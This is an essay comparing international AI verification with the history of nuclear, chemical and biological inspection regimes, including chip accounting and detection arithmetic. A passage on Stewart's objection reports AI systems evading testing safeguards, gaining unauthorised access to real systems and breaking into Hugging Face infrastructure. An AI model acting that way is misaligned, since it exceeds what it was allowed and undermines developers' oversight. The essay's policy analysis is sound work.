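In early 1946 a group of American advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, considered how the world might control atomic energy. They concluded that inspection alone would not work. If each country ran its own uranium mines and enrichment plants, inspectors would constantly have to judge whether it was diverting material to weapons, and a government that later decided to build weapons would already own everything it needed. The advisers therefore proposed an international authority that would own the mines and run the dangerous plants itself. This would also simplify inspection, because any enrichment plant outside the authority's control would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

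Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the UN that June, added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. Under the plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and controls afterwards. It was also secretly building its own bomb, did not want foreign inspectors on its territory, and expected countries friendly to the United States to hold a majority in the new authority.

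In December 1946 the UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no effect, because no system of control could work without the Soviet Union. The talks dragged on until the end of the decade, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb.

Zaidi and Dafoe, whose history covers 1944 to 1951, draw mainly political lessons. They find that radical schemes for international control can attract broad support when a technology seems to threaten everyone, but that this support can be weak and even cynical. Secrecy was important and may have done harm. Technical experts can have great influence if they also understand politics. Public opinion can favour cooperation, though it is often poorly informed and open to manipulation. Zaidi and Dafoe see policymakers improvising more often than following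 a clear strategy.

The warning about weak support applies to the Norwegian-Finnish call. A government gives up very little by signing it, and few of the signatories host a leading AI laboratory, so its 22 signatures are poor evidence that anyone would admit inspectors. In 1946 the country with the technological lead proposed international control, and Baruch could offer the American bombs in exchange, but its main rival refused. In 2026 the leading country rejects the idea, and the states proposing it have much less to inspect or to offer.

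### An agency for promoting nuclear energy

President Eisenhower proposed something more modest in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. The nuclear powers would hand over some of their uranium and other fissile material to an international agency, which would store it and make it available for electricity, medicine and farming. He did not ask any country to give up its weapons or place its whole nuclear industry under international ownership.

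Eisenhower presented the proposal as a way to share civilian technology and prevent the spread of weapons, but Röhrlich finds other motives too. The speech made nuclear technology look legitimate despite its risks, drew public attention away from its military side, and helped the United States shape the emerging order. She concludes that those who write rules for a technology are always claiming leadership as well as managing risk. Her point fits the Security Council debate, where Kratsios called the United States the leader in the field and Fu accused unnamed powers of seeking "digital hegemony".

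Under the statute that took effect in July 1957, the IAEA's first task was to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity. That promise became part of a wider bargain over access to nuclear technology. Inspection came second. The agency could apply safeguards only to projects it had helped, or to others if the states involved asked it to. In those cases its inspectors had broad rights on paper, including access at all times to places, data and people. A country that built a reactor on its own, or with help from a friendly government, didn't have to let them in.

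How much the agency could inspect therefore depended on how much nuclear material passed through it, and very little did. The United States, its main sponsor, preferred to supply other countries directly. The agency's official history, quoted at length in *How effective was the IAEA?* on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gives two reasons. Direct supply let the United States choose its partners, whereas an international agency would have had to serve any member, whatever its politics or alliances. The agency had also failed to develop an effective safeguards system. The lack of supply and the weak safeguards reinforced each other, since an agency that supplied little material had few places to inspect and little chance to show that its inspections worked.

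The official history regards a 1958 American decision as the most serious setback. For political reasons, the United States accepted the safeguards of Euratom, the nuclear organisation of six western European states, in place of the IAEA's. Some of the most advanced nuclear industries outside the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain could then buy American material while, in effect, inspecting themselves. Something similar could happen to an AI agency if the United States and its allies recognised one another's national testing institutes and left the agency to oversee the countries that mattered least.

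The IAEA was weak at first partly because states adopted the controls they could agree on rather than the most reliable ones available. Röhrlich writes that several of the agency's founders believed they could not stop the spread of nuclear weapons anyway, and that the future of nuclear energy looked as uncertain to them as AI's does now.

### Inspections of declared sites

The IAEA's inspection rules expanded slowly. The Board of Governors approved the first set in 1961, for research reactors and other small reactors, and extended the rules to larger plants over the following years. Even then, the rules covered particular reactors and shipments rather than whole countries, so a state could have one reactor under safeguards and another that was never inspected.

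The NPT, which took effect in 1970, changed this by extending safeguards to material that states had produced themselves. In 1971 the Board approved a model for the "comprehensive" agreements that the treaty required. The agency no longer had to wait for a supplier or customer to invite it, because the duty to admit inspectors now came from a treaty that most states would eventually join.

States also limited what the inspectors could do. West Germany and Japan, which had large civilian nuclear industries, worried about commercial secrets and objected to burdens their American competitors would not face. Under the 1971 model, routine inspections took place at agreed points within declared plants, where inspectors compared the material present with the state's accounts. The model also allowed "special inspections" at other locations if the agency considered the state's information inadequate.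 But for two decades the agency never used this power to look for an undeclared site, and in practice it trusted that states had declared everything.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had joined the NPT in 1969, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered it to reveal its weapons programmes and let inspectors go wherever they wanted. The inspectors discovered a large secret effort to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings they had never had reason to enter. The programme had been running for several years, perhaps a decade, according to the official history that Marginal Revolution quotes, and the failure to detect it damaged the agency's credibility more than anything else in thirty years of safeguards.

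Reforms followed in two stages. In 1992 the Board confirmed that the agency could request special inspections at undeclared locations and use intelligence from member states to decide where to look. This required no new treaty, because the 1971 model agreement already gave the agency this power. But a special inspection amounted to a public accusation, and when the agency demanded one in North Korea in 1993, the government refused.

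The agency needed new legal rights to look for hidden work in less confrontational ways. In May 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol, which states can choose to add to their existing agreements, and most have done so. A state that adopts it must report on its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and on research related to nuclear fuel even if it uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with only two. They can also take swabs, which may reveal traces of enriched uranium years later, and ask to visit other places to resolve doubts about the state's reports. Unlike the inspectors in Iraq after the war, they cannot go wherever they choose.

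The IAEA promoted nuclear energy for years before it had strong inspectors, and it gained effective means of searching for undeclared sites only after it had missed Iraq's bomb programme. That programme was discovered because Iraq lost a war. Without that defeat, the weakness in inspections might have stayed hidden for much longer, since every inspection of declared material could have found nothing wrong.

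Institutions do not have to develop in this order. The OPCW had inspectors and a procedure for challenge inspections from the day its convention took effect in 1997. But its negotiators had worked for more than a decade on weapons that armies already knew well, and they finished after the discoveries in Iraq. AI negotiators could learn from the same failure and ask from the start for a right to search for undeclared data centres, though states might not grant it.

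There is still a case for founding a weak agency early. When the Iraqi programme came to light, the IAEA already had trained inspectors, a legal relationship with most of the world's governments and a Board that could approve new rules. The Additional Protocol was ready six years later, whereas the world had taken more than a decade after 1945 to found any nuclear agency. But Iraq had spent years on its enrichment plants and still had not finished a bomb by 1991, while a frontier training run can take weeks. An AI agency that gained the power to search only after a failure might therefore gain it too late.

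### Stewart's objection and the case for borrowing functions

Some nonproliferation specialists think the IAEA is the wrong model for AI, however well the agency works. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, accepts that safeguards provide confidence that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. But he objects that nobody has shown how an AI system would cause a catastrophe, whereas everyone understands how a nuclear weapon would. He argues that states built nonproliferation measures in response to urgent global threats, so they need to agree on what a danger is and that it is credible before they will act together.

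The evidence has changed since Stewart wrote in June 2023. The Norwegian-Finnish call cites AI systems that got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, according to Hindustan Times. Clément Delangue, head of the AI model hosting company Hugging Face, told the Security Council that OpenAI's agents had broken into its infrastructure. These incidents make a loss of control easier to define, because they show systems acting outside the limits their developers set, but they do not show how it would lead to global catastrophe. Delangue warned the Council against "fear-based narratives", according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). Bengio told the same meeting that the dangers were "real and imminent". The agreement that Stewart considered necessary is still missing three years later.

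Nuclear history also suggests that such agreement would not be enough. The effects of an atomic bomb on a city were well known when Baruch presented his plan, but the negotiations still failed. Röhrlich finds it too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima and Nagasaki convinced leaders to stop the spread of the weapons. She also questions a common argument against comparing AI with nuclear technology, that only nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. Most nuclear proliferation crises centered on disputes about where that line lay, and states settled it through political, legal and technical negotiation. AI's blurred boundaries are therefore less unusual than critics assume, but that does not make the software easier to inspect.

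Marginal Revolution does not oppose an international agency in general, but argues that one would need strong American support from outside the agency, and that the United States must therefore lead in AI as it once led in nuclear weapons. The events of 1958 support the point about American backing, but they also show that a sponsor can weaken an agency if the sponsor makes separate arrangements of its own. The blog also expresses concern that an international agreement would lead to excessive regulation within the United States.

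A common reply to Stewart is that governments can borrow the IAEA's functions without copying the agency itself. On one reading of Amodei's list, national institutes could run common tests, and governments could notify one another of incidents through an ordinary diplomatic channel. The United States and China discussed a notification system for AI incidents that affect national security before Trump and Xi met in September 2026, according to The Times of Israel, even though Trump had just rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

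Martin and Kelly (2026) also emphasise functions in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*. They argue that rules can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that others can verify, report on and independently audit. Those functions do not point to one treaty, because reporting and verification are central to both the nuclear and the chemical regimes, while independent audits are more familiar from company regulation.

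The reply works better for some functions than others. A government can adopt a testing standard or report an incident without admitting foreign inspectors, and it can stop if it changes its mind. But for verification between rivals, each needs evidence that the other cannot select or withhold. Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* criticises Amodei for building his international plans around a single coalition of democracies, and proposes that the UN General Assembly start work on verifying frontier AI, drawing on decades of arms-control experience. The assembly could design such a system, but it could not force a country to admit inspectors. The IAEA had to obtain consent for its inspections from one government after another.

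## Counting chips as inspectors count nuclear material

Most of an inspector's work inside a nuclear plant is bookkeeping, and the operator has to explain any difference between the records and the material on site. Several AI researchers want inspectors to keep similar accounts of advanced chips.

### How inspectors balance the books

The IAEA divides each plant into material balance areas, zones in which it can measure whatever goes in or out. For each area the operator keeps a ledger that starts from the last full count and adds or subtracts every later movement. The result is the book inventory, the amount that should be there. At most plants the operator also takes a physical inventory once a year, counting and measuring all the material, and the government sends the IAEA an itemised list.

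Inspectors then check the list. According to Baker, they rely heavily on simple methods such as counting containers, reading serial numbers and tipping cans to test their weight. Radiation detectors and laboratory samples help them catch subtler cheating, such as an operator taking a little from many cans or filling some with a substitute. A full check of a large plant can take ten inspectors two weeks.

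To avoid measuring everything again at each visit, inspectors put seals on containers and cameras in storerooms. If the seal is intact and the camera shows that nobody touched the container, the earlier measurement is still valid. Inspectors check about 25,000 seals a year.

At the end of the period, they work out the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

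Suppose a plant that makes plutonium fuel starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg, ships 490 kg and finds 306 kg at the closing count. It should have 310 kg, so its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 4 kg. A gap like this can arise without theft, because powder sticks to pipes and every scale and laboratory test has a margin of error. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary gives an expected error of 0.5 per cent for plants of this kind, which is also 4 kg on the 800 kg this plant handled. For a plant that handled ten times as much, the expected error would be 40 kg, enough for several bombs.

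For material that operators handle as separate items, such as sealed fuel rods, however, MUF should be zero. Any other result means that something is wrong, even if it is only an error in the paperwork. Chips are also separate items, so inspectors would not have to allow for powder left in pipes when counting them, which makes this part of the job easier than in much of the nuclear industry.

### How much matters, and how soon

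The IAEA plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses during processing. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each type of material into bomb components, assuming it had already built and tested everything else.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb components | Goal for detecting a diversion |
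|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from other forms | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 per cent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from other forms | One month |
| Either material inside used reactor fuel | The same amounts | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

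The detection goals come from the 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary. They apply where the agency has not concluded that a state is free of hidden nuclear work, and it can set longer goals for other states. The goals should roughly match the time a state would need to make weapon components, but for metal they are longer. A state that took plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could finish the components before the next one.

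The same edition specifies how likely inspectors should be to notice that a significant quantity is missing. They check enough items to have either a 90 per cent or a 20 per cent chance, depending on how thorough the check has to be. They also try to keep the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent or less.

Critics have faulted both the quantities and the agency's performance. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, by the American environmental group NRDC, repeats the group's argument that the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be cut about eightfold, to 1 kg of plutonium and about 3 kg of uranium-235. According to the Washington think tank FDD (2017), in 2000 the IAEA fully met its quantity goal at 88 per cent of the 276 facilities with material that could go directly into a bomb, and its timeliness goals at 85 per cent. An AI agency that copied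 these rules would therefore copy a system that often falls a little short of its own targets.

### The same accounts for chips

Two related papers from 2023 worked out how accounts like those kept for nuclear material could cover AI. Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a copy of the weights they are training, and that developers keep records of each large training run. Inspectors could then test whether the recorded run could have produced the saved weights, and so whether the developer had trained the model it declared. They would also need a register of who owns the chips, because a developer with unregistered chips could avoid the procedure. Baker used the history of nuclear arms control to judge whether states would accept such a system and whether inspectors could keep the register accurate.

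*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) makes the general case for starting with compute. Very few companies make chips, suppliers can refuse to sell them, regulators can count them, and large concentrations of them are detectable. Data and algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI, have none of these properties.

Baker imagines a treaty that would give states three duties. They would ensure that every advanced AI chip has a unique identifier and any monitoring features the treaty requires. They would report the locations of these chips and of the machines that make them. They would also keep chips of data-centre quality in factories, data centres, warehouses and scrapping plants, or in transit between them for a limited time. Baker offers the design to show what is possible and does not recommend it as policy.

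| Way to cheat | How inspectors could detect it | Similar practice in arms control |
|---|---|---|
| Make more chips than declared | Instruments on chip-making machines, purchase records, checks at factory exits | Monitoring of exits at missile plants |
| Remove chips from a data centre | Random checks of identifiers, cameras | Item counts, seals and cameras |
| Run a secret data centre | Satellites, purchase records, inspections of suspicious sites | Searches for undeclared nuclear plants |
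| Tamper with a chip's monitoring features | Examination of randomly chosen chips, cameras | Checks on seals and inspectors' equipment |
| Report chips as scrapped and keep them | Inspectors at the scrapping plant, or storage until the chips are obsolete | Supervised destruction of missiles |

Monitoring factory exits is one of the methods that transfer less well to chips. American and Soviet monitors, in teams of thirty, lived next to the other country's missile assembly plants and inspected anything leaving that was large enough to hold a banned missile. Monitors outside a chip factory would have to search even workers' bags, since one bag could hold chips worth a great deal of money.

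A data-centre owner could also hide missing servers as a nuclear plant operator might hide missing material, by borrowing some from another site while inspectors are visiting or by filling the gap with dummies. Baker would therefore have some inspectors watch the exits while others count.

Baker finds at least five layers of defence against the use of hidden chips and three against tampering, and tentatively considers the system highly reliable. That may be too generous, because several of the layers work only if nobody can copy a chip's identifier or move it to another chip.

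Baker also compares costs. The IAEA carries out about 2,900 inspections a year, while in 2023 the world had between 100 and 1,000 large data centres, only some of them with advanced AI chips. Baker estimates that nuclear inspections cost about 0.002 per cent of the world's economic output in lost production. For chips the figure would be 0.006 per cent, even on the extreme assumption that AI chips produced all of the world's economic output and that examining one chip put a hundred out of use for a day. These figures are very rough and leave out the cost of redesigning the chips.

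Baker concludes that verifying rules on large training runs could become no harder than tasks nuclear inspectors have already managed, provided that two preparations come first. Engineers would have to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets or creating security holes. States would have to set up a limited system early, with powers that could expand when political support appears. Baker, who did most of this research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team, calls both "tall orders". The study therefore makes a good case that inspectors could keep track of chips, but a weaker one that they could soon find out what the chips had been used for.

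### A significant quantity of compute

A chip inspectorate would need to know how much computing is enough to matter. Governments have mostly set thresholds for the compute used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's law on frontier models, passed later that year, also uses 10²⁶ FLOP. These rules determine which developers have to report or take precautions, but they don't give inspectors a right to count chips.

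The nuclear figures are based on the physics of a bomb, and they were the same in the IAEA's 2022 glossary as in its 2001 glossary. A compute threshold is only a proxy for what a model might be able to do, which even its developer cannot predict exactly.

To see what such a threshold means for inspectors, take a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Assume that each chip can do 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and that the developer gets 40 per cent of that in practice, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. In a day, one chip then does

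10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

The whole run takes about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer could use 32,000 chips for 90 days, or 200,000 chips for about 15 days.

If inspectors came every 30 days, in line with the IAEA's goal for separated plutonium, three visits would fall within the 90-day run. A developer who knew the schedule could fit the 15-day run between two visits. Even if the developer chose the dates at random, inspectors would have only about an even chance of arriving during it. Short-notice visits would help because the developer could not plan around them. A log on each chip that its owner could not alter would help more, because inspectors could use it to find evidence of the run afterwards, though by then the model would exist.

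How many logs would they have to read? Baker adapts a formula from Shavit for the number of chips that inspectors need to examine each year:

n = F × log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − M/N)

Here N is the number of chips on the register, M the number used in the violation, p the chance of catching it and F the number of inspection rounds a year. Suppose the register covers 20 million chips, the log of any chip used in a forbidden run would reveal it, and inspectors want a 90 per cent chance of finding the run before it ends. Catching the 90-day run takes a round every 90 days, with about 1,430 chips checked in each. The 15-day run requires about 25 rounds a year but only 230 chips in each, because it uses a larger share of the chips. Shortening a run by using more chips therefore means more frequent inspections, but inspectors check about 5,800 chips a year in both cases.

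This number is manageable, but it would not stay manageable for long, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computing. The table shows what happens if the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three or six every year. Both rates are illustrative assumptions, and chip speed is held constant.

| Years from the start | Compute needed, at 3x a year | Chips for a 90-day run | Compute needed, at 6x a year | Chips for a 90-day run |
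|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10,700 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 890 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 |

Smaller runs are harder to find. After two years, inspectors would have to examine about 52,000 of the same 20 million registered chips a year at the slower rate and 210,000 at the faster one. Faster chips would further reduce the number a violator needs.

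How much this matters depends on the purpose of the rules. If governments want to watch the most capable models at any given time, a high threshold can work for years, because leading developers use more efficient methods to train stronger models. If they want to keep a particular ability out of circulation, such as expert help with biological weapons, the threshold has to fall as methods improve, which is why Baker suggests updating it. The falling threshold would eventually cover so many ordinary users of computing that inspections would no longer be practical.

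### Where chips resemble uranium and where they don't

Inspectors can find radioactive traces at a nuclear site years later, but chips leave no such traces. Once someone has erased the memory and moved the servers, the empty hall holds very little evidence of what the chips were used for.

Large groups of chips do use a lot of electricity, however. If each chip, with its share of the server and cooling equipment, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the 32,000 chips in the example need about 45 megawatts and the 200,000 chips about 280. Sites of that size need substations and heavy cooling equipment, which satellites can see and electricity companies know about. But power use becomes less revealing as methods improve. If better methods cut the number of chips needed to a third each year, after two years the 32,000-chip run would need 3,600 chips and about 5 megawatts, which would not stand out among ordinary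 factories.

Counting chips at the factory is more promising. Since so few companies make advanced chips, inspectors could record each one as it leaves the factory, before it reaches a data centre. But factories have already shipped large numbers of them, so the register would have no reliable opening stock. Nuclear inspectors have faced this problem too. When North Korea made its first declaration, the IAEA could tell from physical traces in the nuclear material that the country had separated more plutonium than it admitted. A government that left a few thousand smuggled chips out of its first declaration would not risk being caught this way, and every later balance would show no discrepancy.

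Missing chips also add up across sites. If a data centre could not find 300 of its 100,000 chips, it would look careless but harmless. If a hundred data centres each lost 300, someone could have 30,000 chips, nearly enough for the 90-day run. The IAEA has the same worry about plutonium disappearing a little at a time, and keeps a running total of each area's MUF over several years.

Developers don't need all their chips in one place, either. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023. Splitting a run wastes some computing because connections between sites are slower than those within one, but a developer trying to avoid inspection might accept the loss. If owners had to declare only sites with more than 5,000 chips, a developer could carry out the 90-day run across sixteen sites with 2,000 chips each, and none would appear on the register. A threshold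 based on the total number of chips a developer owns or rents would be harder to evade than one based on the number at each site.

An even bigger difference is that a developer can break the rules without moving a single chip, by secretly training a forbidden model on declared ones. Nuclear material accounting is mainly meant to detect diversion, in which somebody takes plutonium out of peaceful use and the balance comes up short. The nearest nuclear equivalent to secret training is the secret production of plutonium in a declared reactor, which the IAEA calls misuse. Even then, the reactor produces material that inspectors can look for, whereas the training produces a file.

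The comparison with nuclear material is weakest for a trained model's weights. Stolen uranium leaves a shortfall in the accounts, but a thief can copy weights without changing the chip register. Chip accounting therefore works best before a dangerous model exists. After that, preventing the model's spread depends on computer security.

The line between training and use has also blurred since 2023. Developers now put much more computing into models after their initial training. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model attempts a problem many times, and software adjusts the weights to favour the attempts that succeeded. Much of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which looks to an outsider like ordinary use of a finished model. Developers can also get better answers by letting a model work longer on a question, without changing its weights.

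A threshold for the initial training run misses both. California's law deals with only the first problem, by counting later training towards its total. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), to which Baker also contributed, covers rules on deployment as well as development. A chip register could show how much computing power a company has, but inspectors would need other evidence to tell whether the company was using it to serve customers or to build a stronger model.

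### Judging a state as a whole

The IAEA learned from Iraq's secret programme, discovered in 1991, that accurate accounts at declared sites are not enough. Since then the agency has increasingly evaluated each state as a whole. Its analysts work out the "acquisition paths" by which the state could obtain a significant quantity of material. For example, the state might take used fuel from a declared store, secretly reprocess it at a declared plant, and convert the extracted material into metal at a hidden one. The analysts assess what is technically possible, not what the government intends. They then concentrate inspections on the steps that matter most, taking into account the state's nuclear industry, its cooperation with the agency and what inspectors are allowed to do.

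Inspectors also compare information from different sources, which can expose a lie even when no inspector was present. Between 2002 and 2006, Syria's atomic energy agency bought large quantities of the mineral barite. Syria told the IAEA it was for shielding radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents gave its purpose as acid filtration. Syria had also halted deliveries after a building at Dair Alzour was destroyed. The IAEA later judged that the building had very likely been a secret nuclear reactor. Baker points out that detailed declarations are useful even when they are false, because the details make them easier to disprove.

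The IAEA can conclude that all the nuclear material in a country is in peaceful use only if the country has an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, and the agency finds no sign of diversion or hidden activity. At the end of 2020 it had reached this conclusion for 72 of the 131 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*. It was still evaluating the other 59, and for those it could conclude only that the declared material was in peaceful use.

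*Case Study*, von Knebel's analysis of IAEA safeguards and their lessons for AI, says that treating states individually conflicts with the principle of treating them all alike, which had helped to make safeguards acceptable. Critics accused the agency of overreaching. In response to such concerns, the IAEA (2014) assured members that the approach gave it no new rights and that accounting for nuclear material would remain at the core of its work. An AI agency would face the same suspicion, and probably more of it, because only a few states have enough advanced chips to deserve close attention.

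In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) applied this method of evaluation to AI. She identified 24 tools that the IAEA uses to assess a state's nuclear programme and looked for a counterpart to each in model development and compute monitoring. The tools draw on states' reports, inspectors' findings, and other sources such as news reports and trade data. She judged each one by its technical difficulty, the cooperation it would require, who would want it, and how soon it could start.

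Krawec describes a chip inventory, a confidential report in which companies would list all the chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment in a data centre. She rates its feasibility as low because it needs a central authority that can compel companies to submit it. She rates voluntary reporting by developers as medium. Among her published examples, she gives the highest rating to an AI version of the IAEA's database of public information, which automatically collects news, research papers and company announcements twice a day for analysts to check. Independent researchers could build one without permission from any government or company.

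Krawec rates tools by how easily someone could introduce them, not by how much they would reveal. The database scores well because it needs nobody's consent, but for the same reason it would contain mostly what developers had chosen to publish. It could show that a company had ordered more chips than it declared, but not what those chips did during a 15-day training run. To address this limit, Krawec proposes combining the three kinds of information, as the IAEA does, so that each can reveal gaps or contradictions in the others.

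The IAEA's analysis of acquisition paths may be the most useful part to borrow, because it starts with what a state could do rather than what inspectors can count. A government that wanted a forbidden AI model could train it secretly in a declared data centre or in a hidden one built with smuggled chips. It could also rent computing abroad under another name, steal the weights of a finished model, or further train a publicly released one. An accurate national chip register would help with the first two paths, but it would do little about rented computing abroad and almost nothing about stolen or published weights.

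## The failed inspection protocol for biological weapons and how much verification is enough

Thousands of laboratories, breweries and vaccine plants own equipment that could also produce a weapon, and biology has no counterpart to a chip register. Many of these facilities are small, private and protective of their methods. Daley places large AI computing clusters between two cases that Vaynman and Volpe compared. Missile silos are big, fixed and easy to recognise, whereas a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological agent. A training cluster is as visible as a factory, but the same machines may serve customers, researchers and an intelligence agency. The attempt to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is therefore the closest precedent for much of what AI inspectors would face.

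The convention grew out of a British draft of 1969. The United States and the Soviet Union reworked the draft, dropping all formal verification and leaving investigations to the Security Council, where each had a veto. Tucker gives this account in *Biological Weapons Breakdown*, a review of a book by Jez Littlewood, who worked for the secretariat of the later protocol talks. When anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, other members suspected a violation but had no agreed procedure for finding out.

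### The VEREX study and the 1994 mandate

By 1991 several members of the Biological Weapons Convention wanted legally binding checks. President George H. W. Bush's administration argued that nobody could verify the convention because permitted and prohibited work looked too similar. It said that any inspections states would accept would be too limited to find a hidden programme, and so would create false confidence. It also objected that inspections would let foreigners spy on American companies and government laboratories. Tucker points out that the same administration supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspections could not provide certainty either.

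Under pressure from its European allies, the United States agreed to a technical study. A group of government experts known as VEREX met four times in 1992 and 1993 to carry it out and examined 21 possible measures. Some, such as satellite surveillance and monitoring of scientific publications, could be done from a distance. Others required access to a site, including interviews, audits, sampling and permanently installed instruments.

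The experts judged each measure, alone and in combination, by the following criteria:

- the amount and quality of the information it would provide, and what it would miss
- its ability to tell prohibited activities from permitted ones
- its ability to resolve doubts about compliance
- the technology, materials, staff and equipment it would need
- its financial, legal, safety and organisational consequences
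- its effects on research, industry and confidential business information

The experts concluded that some of the measures would strengthen the convention. Tucker stresses that they wrote "would" rather than "might". In *The BWC Protocol*, Ward (2004) calls the results vague and inconclusive, and thinks the exercise mainly served governments that were waiting for American policy to change. Both readings are possible partly because the criteria included no minimum chance of detecting a violation and no limit on false alarms. The experts could therefore find that inspections would be useful without finding that they would be enough.

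American policy changed under President Clinton, whose officials shared the doubts about verification but thought greater openness could still deter violations. In September 1994 a special conference set up the Ad Hoc Group, open to all members, to negotiate a binding agreement. The United States insisted that the negotiators avoid the word "verification".

Governments agreed on the group's mandate by including everyone's aims. It covered the measures to promote compliance that Western states wanted, as well as the existing confidence-building measures. Russia got a section on definitions and "objective criteria", and developing countries and China got one on scientific cooperation and trade.

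### Six years of drafting

The group began work in 1995 and in 1997 moved to a "rolling text", a draft that negotiators revised from session to session. Where delegations disagreed, the draft included their competing wordings in square brackets. Any participating state could block the final agreement, so no government had to give up its bracketed wording early.

Ward describes Russia's proposals as an attempt to weaken the convention's central ban. Russia wanted to replace the ban's test of purpose with definitions of more than a dozen of the convention's terms and quantities of pathogens below which a facility would count as compliant. These thresholds would have made inspections simpler, but a state could have kept a small stock for use in weapons without breaking the rules. A Canadian delegate asked whether the Soviet Union had violated the convention simply because it did not know what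 the words meant.

Russia also tried to restrict investigations. At first it wanted to let only the Security Council authorise them. Later it proposed a long review process that excluded evidence from defectors, and it opposed any investigation of suspicious outbreaks of disease. In 1999, developing countries proposed that the future organisation cut its random visits whenever requests for technical assistance exceeded the planned number. Enough requests would have eliminated that year's random visits.

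On 30 March 2001 the group's chairman, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, issued a "composite text" of about 200 pages. He kept the passages states had agreed on and replaced the rest with his own compromises.

His draft would have created an organisation with three main ways of checking on members. First, states would declare certain facilities and activities, including their biodefence programmes, which develop protection against biological attack. The organisation and other members could ask a state to clarify gaps or contradictions in its declaration. Second, the organisation's staff would visit randomly selected declared sites, making at most seven visits a year in the United States. The host had to approve access and could limit it under rules for protecting secrets, known as managed access. Third, members could request an investigation if they suspected that another state had produced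 or used biological weapons. Tucker considers the rules on visits and biodefence declarations weak but the investigation procedures surprisingly robust.

### Why the United States rejected the draft

The last scheduled session opened on 23 July 2001. *A Turning Point to Nowhere?* (Rissanen, 2001) reports that Tóth listed six areas that still needed work: definitions, declarations, follow-up to declarations, export controls, investigations and the conditions for the protocol to take effect. About fifty states, nearly all the participants, had accepted his text as a basis for finishing the protocol.

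On 25 July the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States would not support the draft "even with changes". He rejected the whole approach as well as the text. According to Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, he argued that on-site visits could expose American companies' secrets while having "almost no chance of discovering anything useful" in suspicious facilities abroad. He added that the protocol did too little to protect American biodefence work, yet would let a violator hide a significant programme at sites it did not have to declare.

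The two reasons Wasil and colleagues give for the rejection, hidden sites and company secrets, therefore both come from the same speech. Mahley also connected them. According to Rissanen, he said that trying to "do more" with the inspection mechanisms would only increase the risk to legitimate activities. Negotiators could not have met his objections by changing how strong the inspections were, because stronger inspections would have endangered secrets and weaker ones would have been less likely to find anything.

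That August, three British academics, Graham Pearson, Malcolm Dando and Nicholas Sims, published a rebuttal that called the rejection a huge mistake and argued that several of the American concerns had no basis in the draft. In November, John Bolton, a senior State Department official, told a BWC conference that violators would never have declared their secret programmes and that the protocol would have given them a "safe harbor". In their reply, *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* (2002), Pearson, Dando and Sims point out that no state would sign an agreement to declare an illegal programme. The protocol would instead have required declarations that others could question, and criminal laws that would also apply to terrorists. They note that the United States had not used the convention's existing consultation procedure against the states it accused, although Cuba had used it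 in 1997.

Part of Pearson and colleagues' argument supports the American side, however. They expected violators to stay out of the protocol because joining would increase their risk of exposure. A refusal to join would have been informative, but inspectors would have gained no new rights in the countries that worried Washington most.

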